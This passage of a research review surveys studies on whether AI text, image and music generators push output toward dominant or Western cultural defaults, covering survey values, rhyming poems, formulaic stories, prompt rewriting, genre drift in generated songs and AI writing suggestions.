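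Other evidence suggests that direct questions understate the lean. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned survey questions into dilemmas, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and compared the probabilities three small models gave to each option. All three leaned further toward secular and self-expression values than they had under direct questioning. When questioned directly, Llama had refused up to 30% of the questions, and 40% of Qwen's answers had clustered in the middle of the scale. The dilemmas still force a choice between two options, though, which users asking for help rarely do.

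*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines personal advice, which is closer to everyday use. The study collected advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas, including arranged marriage and conflicts with parents, for users from ten countries. AI judges scored 840 answers on a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist. The paper reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values overall. The gap was largest in Nigeria, while in Japan the advice was more collectivist than local values.

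Those figures are unreliable, because the survey questions used for comparison don't match the dilemmas. The item used for attitudes to women's careers measures confidence in universities, and the item used for divorce measures respect for authority. The comparisons between prompts don't depend on these items. Naming the user's country made all three models' advice more collectivist. With the country named, switching from English to the user's language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist.

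The shared lean toward self-expression has appeared in different surveys and in concrete dilemmas, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one questionnaire. It is much less certain how strongly this lean shapes the letters, lessons and advice that people request.

### Poems that rhyme too much

Literary form offers a firmer baseline because researchers can compare a model's poems with centuries of published ones. *Cultural Collapse* (Heuser, 2025) used 22 prompts to collect 15,018 poems from nine models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. A program classified both these poems and English-language poems by poets born between 1600 and 2000, counting a poem as rhymed if at least four in ten lines rhymed exactly.

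| | Share of poems that rhyme |
|---|---|
| Published poems before the late 19th century | 84% to 91% |
| Late 19th century | 70% |
| Early 20th century | 14% |
| Postwar poets | 4% |
| AI poems, no form requested | 95% |
| AI poems, unrhymed verse requested | 53% |

The last row combines plain instructions not to rhyme with requests for free verse, blank verse and imitations of Walt Whitman. The rates ranged from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro. Some failures may have occurred because the models hadn't learned what "blank verse" means, since only the ChatGPT models reliably left such poems unrhymed. The models are also old, and newer ones may follow these instructions better.

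The models' high rate of rhyme looks more like content bias than conformity. Heuser notes that most training text comes from the past century, when published poets had largely given up rhyme. If models learned mainly from those poets, conformity would have made rhyme even rarer. Conformity could produce a rate higher than in any historical period if models learned from an even mix of poems from all the half-centuries. Such a mix would rhyme about two thirds of the time, and a sharpening exponent of 4 would raise that to 94%.

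Heuser also tested whether training data contain a disproportionate number of rhymed poems by searching an open collection for known poems and checking which ones the closed models could recite. Rhymed poems were no more likely to turn up than unrhymed ones. The test does not cover song lyrics, greeting cards or amateur verse, which may rhyme more often than the work of published poets.

The clearest evidence comes from two versions of Llama 3.1 with the same pretraining. Heuser gave both the first five lines of published poems to complete and discarded completions that seemed memorized. For postwar poems, the pretrained version rhymed about 10% of the time and the instruction-tuned version about 60%. If rhymed and unrhymed verse are the only two forms, raising each form's share to an exponent above 1 only makes the more common form more dominant. That can't turn a 10% share into a majority,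 so something in the tuning must have favoured rhyme. Heuser suggests that training a model to please its users pushes it toward forms that seem conventional or pleasing.

Typicality bias could contribute indirectly. If rhymed poems are more predictable than unrhymed ones, their share could grow even when they start as a minority, as Diwali's did relative to the saints' days.

### One plot for 236 countries

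In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, for *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025). The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country. The typical protagonist lives in or returns to a small town, finds that its people have lost touch with their traditions, and solves the problem by organizing a festival or other community event. In a Ghanaian example, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old dances, so the protagonist arranges a festival and teaches them.

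Nationality shows mainly in surface details. The Norwegian stories have fjords, forest spirits and heroines called Freya, a rare name in Norway today. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 are titled "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the 50 American stories have titles beginning with "The Last Train". Palestinian and Israeli stories have olive trees. In the terms used earlier, the setting is a caricature and the plot looks like a replacement.

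Such a plot can displace the kind found in Norwegian folktales. Their best-known hero, Askeladden, leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents and wins the princess and half the kingdom, with no thought of going home or organizing a festival.

The shared plot resembles that of Hallmark films, which are American television romances. In 40% of 424 such films, the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up. But the generated stories contain almost no romance, so they don't simply copy the genre. Rettberg and Wigers suspect the blandness comes partly from filters and tuning that remove violence and other sensitive material. Hamilton and Mimno made a similar guess about the lighthouse keepers in their stories.

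The evidence is limited to one small model and one prompt, and most of the stories are in English. The finding about plot comes from a close reading of the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories and samples from other countries, not from a count across all 11,800 stories. Exceptions include Indian stories whose heroines leave their village to get an education and Palestinian stories in which soldiers attack. There is also no human baseline, and a Norwegian writer given the same vague prompt might also write about a fjord.

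### Conventional forms and liberal values

In surveys, models favour tolerance and self-expression, which are most common in rich liberal countries today, but their poems and stories in these studies are more traditional. The poems follow a convention that most poets abandoned a century ago, and in GPT-4o mini's stories people find happiness by restoring old traditions.

Heuser found both tendencies in one study. When asked which authors Random House published in a given year between 1950 and 2000, 12 models invented lists in which about half the authors were white. The true share was 90% to 95%. When they listed novelists from 1800 to 2000, most of the models made 90% to 100% of them women, compared with 40% to 50% in reality. The Random House prompt offered "White", "Black" and "Person of Color" as options, which may have encouraged a mixture. Still, a model that only exaggerated historical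 majorities would have overstated the share of white authors.

In Nguyen and Ahmad's survey, GPT-4o mini was both the most self-expressive and the most traditional of the ten models. In a rough comparison, its tendency to write about heritage festivals fits the traditional result better than the self-expressive one.

Naming a country in the prompt also seems to change the values a model expresses more than the literary forms it uses. Naming Jordan reduced the distance between GPT-4o's survey answers and Jordanians' answers by more than 90%. Naming Norway added fjords and spirits to GPT-4o mini's stories but left the plot mostly unchanged. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks differ, but survey answers may be easier to shift because each is a single number, while a Norwegian plot would require changes throughout the story.

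## Do image models treat one country's culture as the default?

A picture has to show details that text can leave out. A story can mention breakfast without naming the food, but an image model has to draw a particular food. If the prompt names no country, the food it draws is part of its default output.

Most text-to-image systems use a method called diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The image model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by those numbers, until a picture remains. Developers train the model to do this by adding noise to captioned pictures.

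Many commercial systems use prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, usually making it much longer, and the image model receives only the new version. Users typically can't turn it off, and the web versions don't show them the new text. Urman and colleagues give the example of a request to DALL-E 3 for "an opposition politician in Australia". The rewritten prompt placed the politician in front of the Sydney Opera House and added a koala on a eucalyptus tree.

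### Pictures with no country named

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open image models on 36 subjects, such as chefs, houses and desserts. Some prompts named China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States, and others named no country. The researchers grouped each model's pictures by similarity and compared how each country's pictures were distributed across the groups. Their proximity score, the harmonic mean of two measures of overlap, is 1 when two distributions are identical.

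The pictures with no country named were closest to the American ones, with a similarity score of 0.892 (95% interval 0.844 to 0.931). The Chinese and Korean pictures were about as close to each other, at 0.888, and the Kenyan and Nigerian pictures scored 0.864. In all five models, both the American pictures and those with no country named looked more modern than traditional.

None of the six countries is European, so the default might have been just as close to German or French pictures. Urman and colleagues included European countries, although they mainly compared rewritten prompts rather than pictures. They wrote 280 prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", and submitted each one to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 in English with no country named. They then submitted it for 31 combinations of language and country, for example in Italian with "in Italy" added.

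In all three, the rewritten prompts for the United States were the closest in meaning to those with no country, at an embedding distance of 0.21 to 0.31. Britain came next (0.24 to 0.35), then Germany, while Finland reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. Language alone can't explain this order, because the prompts for India and Australia were also in English but were further from the default than the German ones. The length of the rewritten prompts can't explain it either, since it accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation.

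A system can vary the people in a picture but keep a standard setting. When asked for "a family", DALL-E 3 rewrote the prompt to include an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. They were having a picnic in a park, with sandwiches and lemonade on a checked blanket.

The way people write captions could produce an American default even if models don't exaggerate their training data. The default looks like an exaggeration because the United States accounts for only a minority of the captions in the image collections described earlier. But a couple in Ohio will probably caption their photograph "our wedding", while an American travel site will caption one from Jaipur "Indian wedding". If most captions that name no country come from Americans, a model that copies its data faithfully will draw an American wedding unless the prompt specifies otherwise.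 Neither study tested this explanation.

### What the rewriting step adds

Urman and colleagues also measured whether the rewriting step describes a country with the same few words whatever the subject. They collected the words it added to each country's prompts and identified the distinctive ones, which were frequent for that country and rare for others. The flattening score is

(prevalence + spread) / 2

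Prevalence is the share of added words that are distinctive, counting each word once. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. If 18% of the added words are distinctive and 90% of the prompts contain one of the top ten, the score is the average, 0.54.

Switzerland and the Nordic countries had the highest scores, up to 0.55 for Finland with Swedish prompts. In these cases, the systems added one of the top ten words to 77% to 96% of the prompts, such as "snow" and "pine" for Finland or "alpine" and "chalet" for Switzerland, even when the subject was advertising or politics. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. The systems therefore narrowed prompts for Switzerland and Finland, two rich European countries, more than those for Romania, which doesn't fit a simple division between the West and everyone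 else.

A high score shows repetition, which isn't always an error, since Finland is snowy for part of the year. To check for stereotypes, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each country. Egypt's prompts gained pyramids and sphinxes, and Mexico's gained sombreros, mariachi bands and cacti. Similar words appeared in all three systems. The researchers used their own judgement to call these words stereotypes, and some cases are debatable. Saudi Arabia's list, for example, includes the thobe, a long robe that many Saudi men wear every day.

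The next experiment separated the effect of rewriting from that of the image model. The researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts for the United States, Britain, Australia and India to two image models that have no rewriting step. Another model then described the pictures. With rewriting, the average flattening score of the descriptions rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for one image model and from 0.85 to 0.98 for the other, an increase of about 15% for each. The increase was largest for Britain, at 34% and 52%.

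The small increase in these figures probably understates how much rewriting added to the existing cultural narrowing, because the score counts any distinctive word, and most of the words that set the original pictures apart had nothing to do with culture. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only after rewriting. India was an exception, because the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts. Rewriting added marigolds and rangoli (decorative floor patterns).

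Safety filters also affect countries unequally. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China and 50% of those about Russia, even after up to 25 attempts at each, but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused none. A refused prompt produces no depiction of the country at all, though the refusals were presumably meant to avoid political controversy.

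### What people expect to see

Nayak and colleagues asked people from ten countries to judge pictures that four image models had made of their own country's greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and holidays. In 44% of the ratings, the picture fell short of what the rater expected. This figure includes pictures that were partly right.

In 68% of these cases, the rater said the picture failed to meet an expectation stated in the prompt, and in 49% the rater said it failed to meet an unstated one (18% involved both). Pictures therefore failed to meet unstated expectations in about 22% of all ratings. This figure is the better measure of missing cultural knowledge, because image models also leave out stated objects when the subject has nothing to do with culture. The study had no culture-free prompts for comparison.

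Raters in Japan and Iran objected mostly to things the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothes. In Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments concerned things the prompt had asked for. Pictures of South Africa tended to look generic or Western. But Canadians also complained that the pictures left out Indigenous people, so even a rich English-speaking country's minorities can be missing.

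Malakouti and colleagues compared pictures of social activities in 16 countries, including dances, meals and funerals. Their faithfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the measures of expected, unfounded and exaggerated elements described earlier. Here, the Global North is the United States, Spain, Italy, Germany and France, and the Global South is the other 11 countries.

| | Global North | Global South |
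|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The gap is small but appears in all six models. China is an exception, scoring among the best despite being in the Global South group. The models did best on activities that look similar in many places, such as concerts, and worst on those with strong local traditions, such as celebrations.

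Part of the gap may come from the measure, because the language models that generated the lists of expected elements may have less information about Nigeria than about Italy. Raters from the countries marked 90% of the listed elements as correct, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

An image model may leave out a culture's features because it never learned them, or because the prompt didn't bring them out. *Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two multilingual image models with prompts in 15 languages. Some prompts contained only a noun phrase, such as the Turkish for "a traditional building", and others also named the culture. Two other AI models classified each picture into one of 15 language regions or marked it as unclear.

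The bare noun phrases often produced neutral or English-looking pictures. The researchers compared the text encoder's internal activity with and without the culture named in the prompt. The difference was concentrated in one layer, where a few units, which they call neurons, responded strongly to each culture. They then amplified those neurons while still prompting with bare noun phrases. The table shows how often the guesses were correct.

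| | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase only | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| Noun phrase only, neurons amplified | 30.1% | 33.9% |
| Culture named | 44.4% | 35.6% |

In PEA-Diffusion, amplifying the neurons worked almost as well as naming the culture. Switching them off while the culture was named cut the accuracy from 35.6% to 7.7%, close to random guessing. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons cut it only to 33.0%. So these models had learned cultural features that they didn't use by default. Naming a country had a similar effect on GPT-4o's answers to the values survey.

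However, the test may penalize accurate pictures. It counts a picture as a failure if nobody can tell where it comes from, but one prompt was for a metal box, and a real metal box in Warsaw may look like one in Chicago. The test may also favor caricatures, because their origin is easy to recognize, although the researchers tried to exclude stereotypes from their reference images.

Unused knowledge also can't explain every failure, since more than half of the guesses were wrong even when the prompt named the culture. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studied 300 cultural items from 64 countries, including rare ones such as banku, a Ghanaian dish which it classes as a dumpling. When the prompt was just "banku", an image model drew a bank. When the prompt added Ghana, the model drew a man. When the prompt also said that banku is a type of dumpling, the model drew a generic dumpling that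 did not look Ghanaian. DALL-E 3 failed to draw a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, when the prompt said that it came from Ethiopia.

The remedy depends on whether the model has learned the cultural form. If it has but doesn't show it, a more specific prompt or a change to the model's internal activity can help. A rewriting step could supply such prompts if the details it added were accurate. Nayak and colleagues had a language model add missing objects, family roles and settings to 200 of their worst-performing prompts. An automatic score rose from 7.3 to 8.4, though no people rated the new pictures. If the model hasn't learned the form, as with banku, it needs more examples, which a community might provide by tuning a model on its own pictures.

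### Repeated edits and automatic scores

Users can also try to correct a picture by editing it. *Exposing Blindspots* asked five editing models to change a picture to represent a given subject in a given country, then to repeat the edit four times on the result. Seventeen people, each rating only their own country, scored the pictures for quality and cultural representation.

After five rounds, the combined score had fallen by an average of 55% for Nigeria, 54% for the United States and 17% for Kenya. The score fell about as much for American targets as for Nigerian ones, so the decline is not evidence of a drift toward American culture. Much of it was probably general damage to the pictures, because an automatic score of visual appeal also fell, and that score correlated closely with the human ratings (0.78). Stable Diffusion 3.5's score fell only about 3%, but it also altered the pictures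 least.

Another test does suggest an American default. When told to transform a picture into a country's "style", two editing models often produced paintings or drawings for other countries but kept the American versions photographic. This finding comes from looking through examples rather than counting them.

CLIPScore, a common automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, rose by 0.7% on average despite the damage from repeated editing. In the study of social activities, it had almost no correlation with ratings by people from the country shown. The faithfulness score of Malakouti and colleagues had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, about the same as asking GPT-4o to judge the picture (0.48). Human raters correlated with one another at 0.58.

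Nayak and colleagues found that the best automatic score correlated with raters' judgements at 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between raters. Low agreement between people limits how well any automatic score can do. The correlation also depends on what raters are asked. In the study by Rege and colleagues, scores based on similarity to photographs or text correlated at up to about 0.5 with judgements of whether a picture resembled real examples, but never above 0.28 with judgements of how likely the picture was to be found in the rater's country.

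### Which defaults would people accept?

*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) involved 59 people from 19 countries in workshops and evaluations of AI-generated pictures. In one workshop exercise, a request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American-style bacon and eggs. Most participants objected. Some accepted that a model needs a default when the prompt is ambiguous, but said it should not always be Western.

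Groups from eight countries judged 312 Gemini-generated pictures of their own cultures. They found stereotypes in nearly 75% of them and considered about half of those demeaning. The raters in the study by Nayak and colleagues had reported stereotypes in only 10% to 16% of pictures. Those raters saw one picture at a time, while the groups compared and discussed several for each prompt. The groups were also very small and included the researchers themselves.

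The Swiss group found a stereotype in every picture but considered none of them demeaning, because Switzerland promotes the same idealized image to tourists. The Ugandan group considered 60% of its pictures demeaning. Even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, the pictures showed rural poverty, and one evaluator feared that this would deter tourists.

In some of these pictures, the dominant form came from a nearby country rather than the United States. Kazakh evaluators found Uzbek and Russian elements in the clothing shown for their country, and South Koreans found Chinese and Japanese ones. A German-speaking Swiss evaluator objected to Bavarian lederhosen in pictures of Switzerland, which the French-speaking evaluators had not noticed. A national panel may therefore miss an error that is obvious to people from one region. In the study by Urman and colleagues, Imagen 4's rewriting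 step also added "lederhosen" to Swiss prompts.

Naming the culture did not help some people. A Rohingya participant from Myanmar had tried accurate descriptions in almost every available system, but the faces and objects still looked nothing like those of the Rohingya.

Workshop participants suggested that a system could show pictures from several cultures when a prompt is ambiguous, or take the user's location into account. They also wanted it to indicate when it lacks knowledge, rather than, for example, drawing an Ethiopian injera or a chapati when someone asks for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. One participant proposed that systems refuse to depict communities that have chosen to keep their culture out of the training data.

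## Does AI-generated music drift toward mainstream genres?

Services such as Suno and Udio turn a short description of a style into a finished song. Someone who asks for a ghazal, a South Asian form of sung poetry, may get a song in the right language with the tuning, ornaments and rhythm of pop. The companies do not publish their training data, so researchers have studied the datasets that academics use and the songs the services produce.

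### Regional shares of music datasets

*Music for All* (Mehta, Chauhan et al., 2025) surveyed 152 papers that introduced music datasets totaling more than a million hours of audio. It reports that only 5.7% of the hours come from non-Western genres. However, its regional figures add up to only about 10,400 hours, presumably because most of the audio has no regional label. Europe accounts for 6,128 of these hours, East Asia for 2,747, South Asia for 89, the Middle East for 38 and Africa for 28.

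The 5.7% also depends on which regions count as Western. The survey includes East Asia among them, and counting it as non-Western would raise the non-Western share to about 32%. A few datasets can change the result too. *Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) includes about 1,000 more hours from South Asia and the Middle East, and puts the Global South's share at 14.6%. Africa still has only 28 hours in that count, so the scarcity of African music is a firmer finding than either the 5.7% or the 14.6%.

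Europe leads partly because much of its classical music is out of copyright. Commercial systems may have learned from a very different mixture.

### Notation, tuning and genre labels

About half of the music-generation papers in *Missing Melodies* work with symbolic music, which stores notes as data instead of recorded sound. The usual format is MIDI, the standard that connects digital instruments. *LIMITER* (2025) notes that MIDI has the twelve equal steps of the Western octave built in, and that its newer version allows only limited departures from them.

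Musicians measure the interval between two frequencies in cents:

interval = 1200 × log₂(f₂/f₁)

Western music divides the octave into 12 steps of 100 cents each. In the Arabic mode bayati starting on D, the second note is about 150 cents above the first, halfway between E flat and E. A plain MIDI note must be either E flat or E, and either choice loses the interval that gives the mode much of its character. Programmers can add a separate command that bends the pitch, as *Grammatical Structure and Grammatical Variations in Non-Metric Iranian Classical Music* (2025) does for Iranian quarter tones, but a model trained only on note numbers never receives the bends. Music without a regular beat also fits poorly into a format that assumes one.

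Labels also lose information. *Who Gets Heard?* (Mehta, Chauhan et al., 2025) points out that datasets distinguish Western microgenres such as melodic house but group very different traditions under "world" or "ethnic", often with no record of where a piece came from. If the captions call both Moroccan Gnawa and Japanese taiko drumming "world music", a model cannot learn which name belongs to which sound.

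Models that learn from recordings can in principle reproduce any pitch. Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MazzikaAI* with Lyria RealTime, a Google model that generates music in real time. One set of prompts spelled out the notes of bayati, whose second note is half-flat, and the other described a generic Western scale. Among the short slices of sound in which the melody was near the second note, 59.4% were at the half-flat pitch with the detailed prompts, compared with 24.1% with the generic ones.

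The counts differ much less than the percentages. The half-flat note accounted for about 386 of 650 slices with the detailed prompts and 369 of 1,530 with the generic ones, from similar amounts of audio. The detailed prompts therefore seem to have reduced the Western versions of the note more than they increased the Arabic one. Under both sets of prompts, the total sound energy was also spread almost evenly over E flat, the half-flat note and E, so the half-flat note never became a stable step of the scale.

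Language models can write music in a text format called ABC notation. In *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation*, Kader, Sazzad and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for songs in two Bengali traditions, named after the poets Rabindranath Tagore and Kazi Nazrul Islam. Three musically trained annotators judged 20 pieces from each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pieces sounded like South Asian classical music 95% of the time but matched the requested tradition only 40% of the time. It answered 90.8% of the music theory questions correctly, so a lack of textbook knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch. ABC notation may be part of the problem, because it cannot express the continuous glides between notes that these traditions use.

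### Generated songs compared with real recordings

The broadest test of commercial systems is GlobalDISCO, a dataset that Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) present in *Bias Beyond Borders*. They selected up to 374 artists from each of 79 countries, using the online database MusicBrainz. A Gemini model turned each artist's biography and genre tags into a short description of the style, and wrote new lyrics. Four systems (Suno v4, Udio v1.5, Mureka v6 and Riffusion's FUZZ 0.8) then generated songs from these. The dataset contains 73,792 generated songs in 147 languages, based on about 9,300 artists, with links to 92,859 real tracks for comparison.

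Three encoders turned the generated and real tracks into embeddings. One of the two measures of the gap between them was the Fréchet audio distance:

FAD = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings of the two groups. The matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the tracks in each group vary, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The distance grows if the generated songs differ from the real ones on average or if they are less varied. The other measure, the kernel audio distance, compares the two groups without assuming that the embeddings follow a bell curve. The table shows it for one encoder, PANNs, where lower numbers mean a closer match.

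| | Mureka | Suno | Udio | Riffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 8.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Western Europe | 11.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Latin America | 10.8 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 14.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Southern Asia | 15.7 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Northern Africa | 14.7 | 12.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15.5 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

In every system, songs for Africa and Southern Asia were further from real recordings than songs for Northern America and Western Europe. Songs for Eastern Asia were also far from real recordings, although the region is well represented in the research datasets, so representation in those datasets poorly predicts how the commercial systems perform.

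A large distance does not by itself show a drift toward Western music. It could also come from differences in recording quality or from an encoder that handles some instruments poorly. Mehta and colleagues found that 67.5% of the clips used to train PANNs contain a guitar, piano or drums, while fewer than 3% contain a sitar, tabla, accordion or bagpipes. The other two encoders produced similar regional rankings, but they may have similar gaps.

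Solak and colleagues tested for drift more directly. For the six regional genres with the worst scores, they measured whether the generated songs were closer to real recordings of the same genre or to real pop and rock. Mureka's songs were closer to pop and rock in five of the six genres. Suno's ghazals and operas were closer to real pop than to real ghazals and operas. In these cases, the models replaced the style described in the prompt with a mainstream one.

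These six regional genres were the worst, so the result does not extend to all of them. K-pop and southern hip hop, which have large international audiences, scored about as well as mainstream genres. Australian pub rock did badly, although it comes from a rich English-speaking country. The paper reports this kind of drift for only two of the four systems. People can hear the drift in the paper's published listening examples, but the researchers chose clear cases, so the examples don't show how common it is.

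Without the training data, nobody can tell whether Suno exaggerates the dominance of pop or reproduces it. (Researchers could estimate the weak conformity of hip-hop producers only because a public database lists the drum breaks those producers sampled.) GlobalDISCO also does not test default output, because every prompt described a style.

### Adapting models to Hindustani and makam music

*Music for All* also tests a possible remedy on two open models. MusicGen predicts compressed pieces of sound one after another, while Mustango uses diffusion, as most image models do. The researchers left the original models unchanged and added small modules called adapters, each with 2 million parameters, about 0.1% of the full model. They trained the adapters on 19 hours of Hindustani classical music, which builds melodies on frameworks called ragas, and 97 hours of Turkish makam, which has its own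 system of melodic modes.

Two experienced listeners for each tradition compared ten-second clips. The table sets their overall preference beside the Fréchet audio distance.

| | Distance before | Distance after | Version listeners preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustango, Hindustani | 6.36 | 5.18 | Adapted |
| MusicGen, Hindustani | 40.05 | 40.04 | Original |
| Mustango, makam | 8.65 | 2.57 | Original |
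| MusicGen, makam | 39.65 | 39.68 | Adapted, slightly |

The adapters helped in only two of the four cases, raising listeners' ratings by 8% for Mustango and 4% for MusicGen. Mustango's distance from real makam fell by 70%, yet listeners liked the result less, so the distance score is not reliable on its own. The adapted Mustango also came last on prompts that combined Hindustani music with other genres, apparently because it had lost some of its earlier abilities.

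*Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2025), a follow-up study, suggests why the gains differed. It tested several kinds and sizes of adapter using 209 hours of Hindustani music and 157 hours of makam. Adapters with about 40 million parameters generally worked best. In MusicGen, a type that detects short patterns suited Hindustani music, which has quick ornaments, while a type that connects distant moments suited makam, in which a performance moves gradually between modes.

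Mustango may have struggled because it was originally trained with chords and beats along with the text. The researchers left these out when adapting it because Hindustani music and makam are built on melody rather than harmony. They suspect that the model could not keep its melody and rhythm stable without the chords and beats. If so, a design suited to Western harmony put the model at a disadvantage with these traditions. The study again had only two judges, and it compared adapted models only with one another, so it doesn't show how much the better adapters improve on the original models.

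### Genres that remain distinct

Other evidence shows that generated music does not all sound alike. For *MMGenre* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Suno v4.5 produced songs with Chinese lyrics in ten broad genres, including pop, rock, rap and classical. The genres formed separate clusters, and an automatic tagger identified the right one on its first guess 76% of the time. The researchers had already used the same tagger to remove songs that didn't fit their genre, which probably raised the figure. The test also covered only broad genres, and a system that keeps rock and rap distinct can still make a ghazal sound like pop.

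The same study found a much stronger bias toward pop in singing synthesizers, which generate vocals from a written melody and lyrics. Public datasets for these systems consist mostly of pop. Eight synthesizers performed melodies from the Suno songs, and their voices sounded much the same in every genre. On a five-point scale of how well the singing fitted rock, two scored 1.3 and 1.6, compared with 4.8 for Suno's own vocals. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the scores, which agreed well with people's ratings on a sample of 100 clips.

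Two more hours of training on AI-generated rock raised one synthesizer's score from 1.5 to 4.9, which is strong evidence that the pop sound came from the training data. Feng and colleagues suggest that the synthesizer outscored Suno because it exaggerated typical rock features, which would make its output a mild caricature. Rock is also easier to imitate than Hindustani music, because standard notation can represent most of rock's notes.

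### What users ask for

Few AI-generated ghazals will exist if few people request them, even if the systems make them well. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025) covers 101,953 songs that users of Suno and Udio published between May and October 2024. On Udio, 71% of the lyrics were in English, compared with 47% on Suno. No Indian language was among the 15 most common. (The paper lists one as "Indian", but its language code is the one for Indonesian.) The language detector may have missed some Hindi written in Latin letters.

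Udio replaces the names of real artists in prompts with general descriptions of their style. The ten names it replaced most often, including Drake, Taylor Swift, the Beatles and Bach, all belong to European or North American artists. Many other requests had little to do with the mainstream. People made songs for birthdays, pets and coffee, and the largest group of English lyrics was 854 worship songs, mostly Christian and Muslim.

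The systems themselves can influence what users request. Both services suggest tags for users to click, and *Who Gets Heard?* argues that menus full of words such as "cinematic" and "relaxing" steer people away from less familiar traditions. Someone who gets a poor ghazal may stop asking for one, or may never publish it, so it would be missing from these data. However, user demand cannot explain the regional gaps in GlobalDISCO, because the researchers requested the regional styles themselves.

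### Effects on living traditions

*Who Gets Heard?* warns that generated music could erode traditions by reducing listeners' exposure to them and musicians' income from them. The paper draws on interviews with researchers and music professionals and does not measure any such loss. The experiments on generated music described above did not follow musicians, students or audiences over time either.

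The danger probably depends on how people learn and use the music. A student who learns ragas from a teacher hears the glides and ornaments that written notation leaves out, and may ignore a bad imitation. A musician who earns a living from advertisements or wedding videos could lose work to a generated song that satisfies the customer but not other musicians. Researchers could measure any effect on the music itself by recording whether young singers' tuning and ornaments change as they use these systems. They would also have to account for film songs and streaming, which expose the same singers to pop.

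## Do people who use AI start to write and speak in the dominant style?

A model can favour American food or standard grammar without changing how anyone writes, because people can ignore its suggestions, edit them or ask for something else. Researchers have looked for changes in what people produce by comparing writers with and without AI, and by searching news, podcasts and computer code for shifts since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most of these studies measure homogenization. A study also needs a record of how a dominant group writes without AI to show that people are moving toward that group.

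### An experiment with Indian and American writers

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words. Three were about favourites, one each on a food, a celebrity or public figure, and a festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, which the researchers chose because it might reveal values without mentioning cultural objects.

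GPT-4o made suggestions to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random. Whenever they paused, it offered up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing tab or dismiss by continuing to type. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without suggestions.

The researchers did not tell GPT-4o to favour any country. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. With one exception, the first celebrity it suggested to Indian writers was Western. The Indians still relied on it more than the Americans did. On average, 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts came from suggestions, compared with 42% for the Americans. In a typical task, the Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and the Americans accepted 19%. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Gao and colleagues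 also found a higher acceptance rate among Indians.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared the embeddings of Indian and American texts on the same topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for unaided writers and 0.54 for writers who used AI. Texts also became more alike within each country. All four groups wrote texts of similar length, so the rise is unlikely to be the length artifact that Liu and Shu describe.

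A simple classifier was also less accurate at telling the two nationalities apart when they wrote with AI: its accuracy was 90.6% for unaided texts and 83.5% for AI-assisted ones. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, which is only slightly better than the 55% it would have achieved by labeling every AI-assisted email "Indian". However, there were only 53 unaided and 65 assisted emails.

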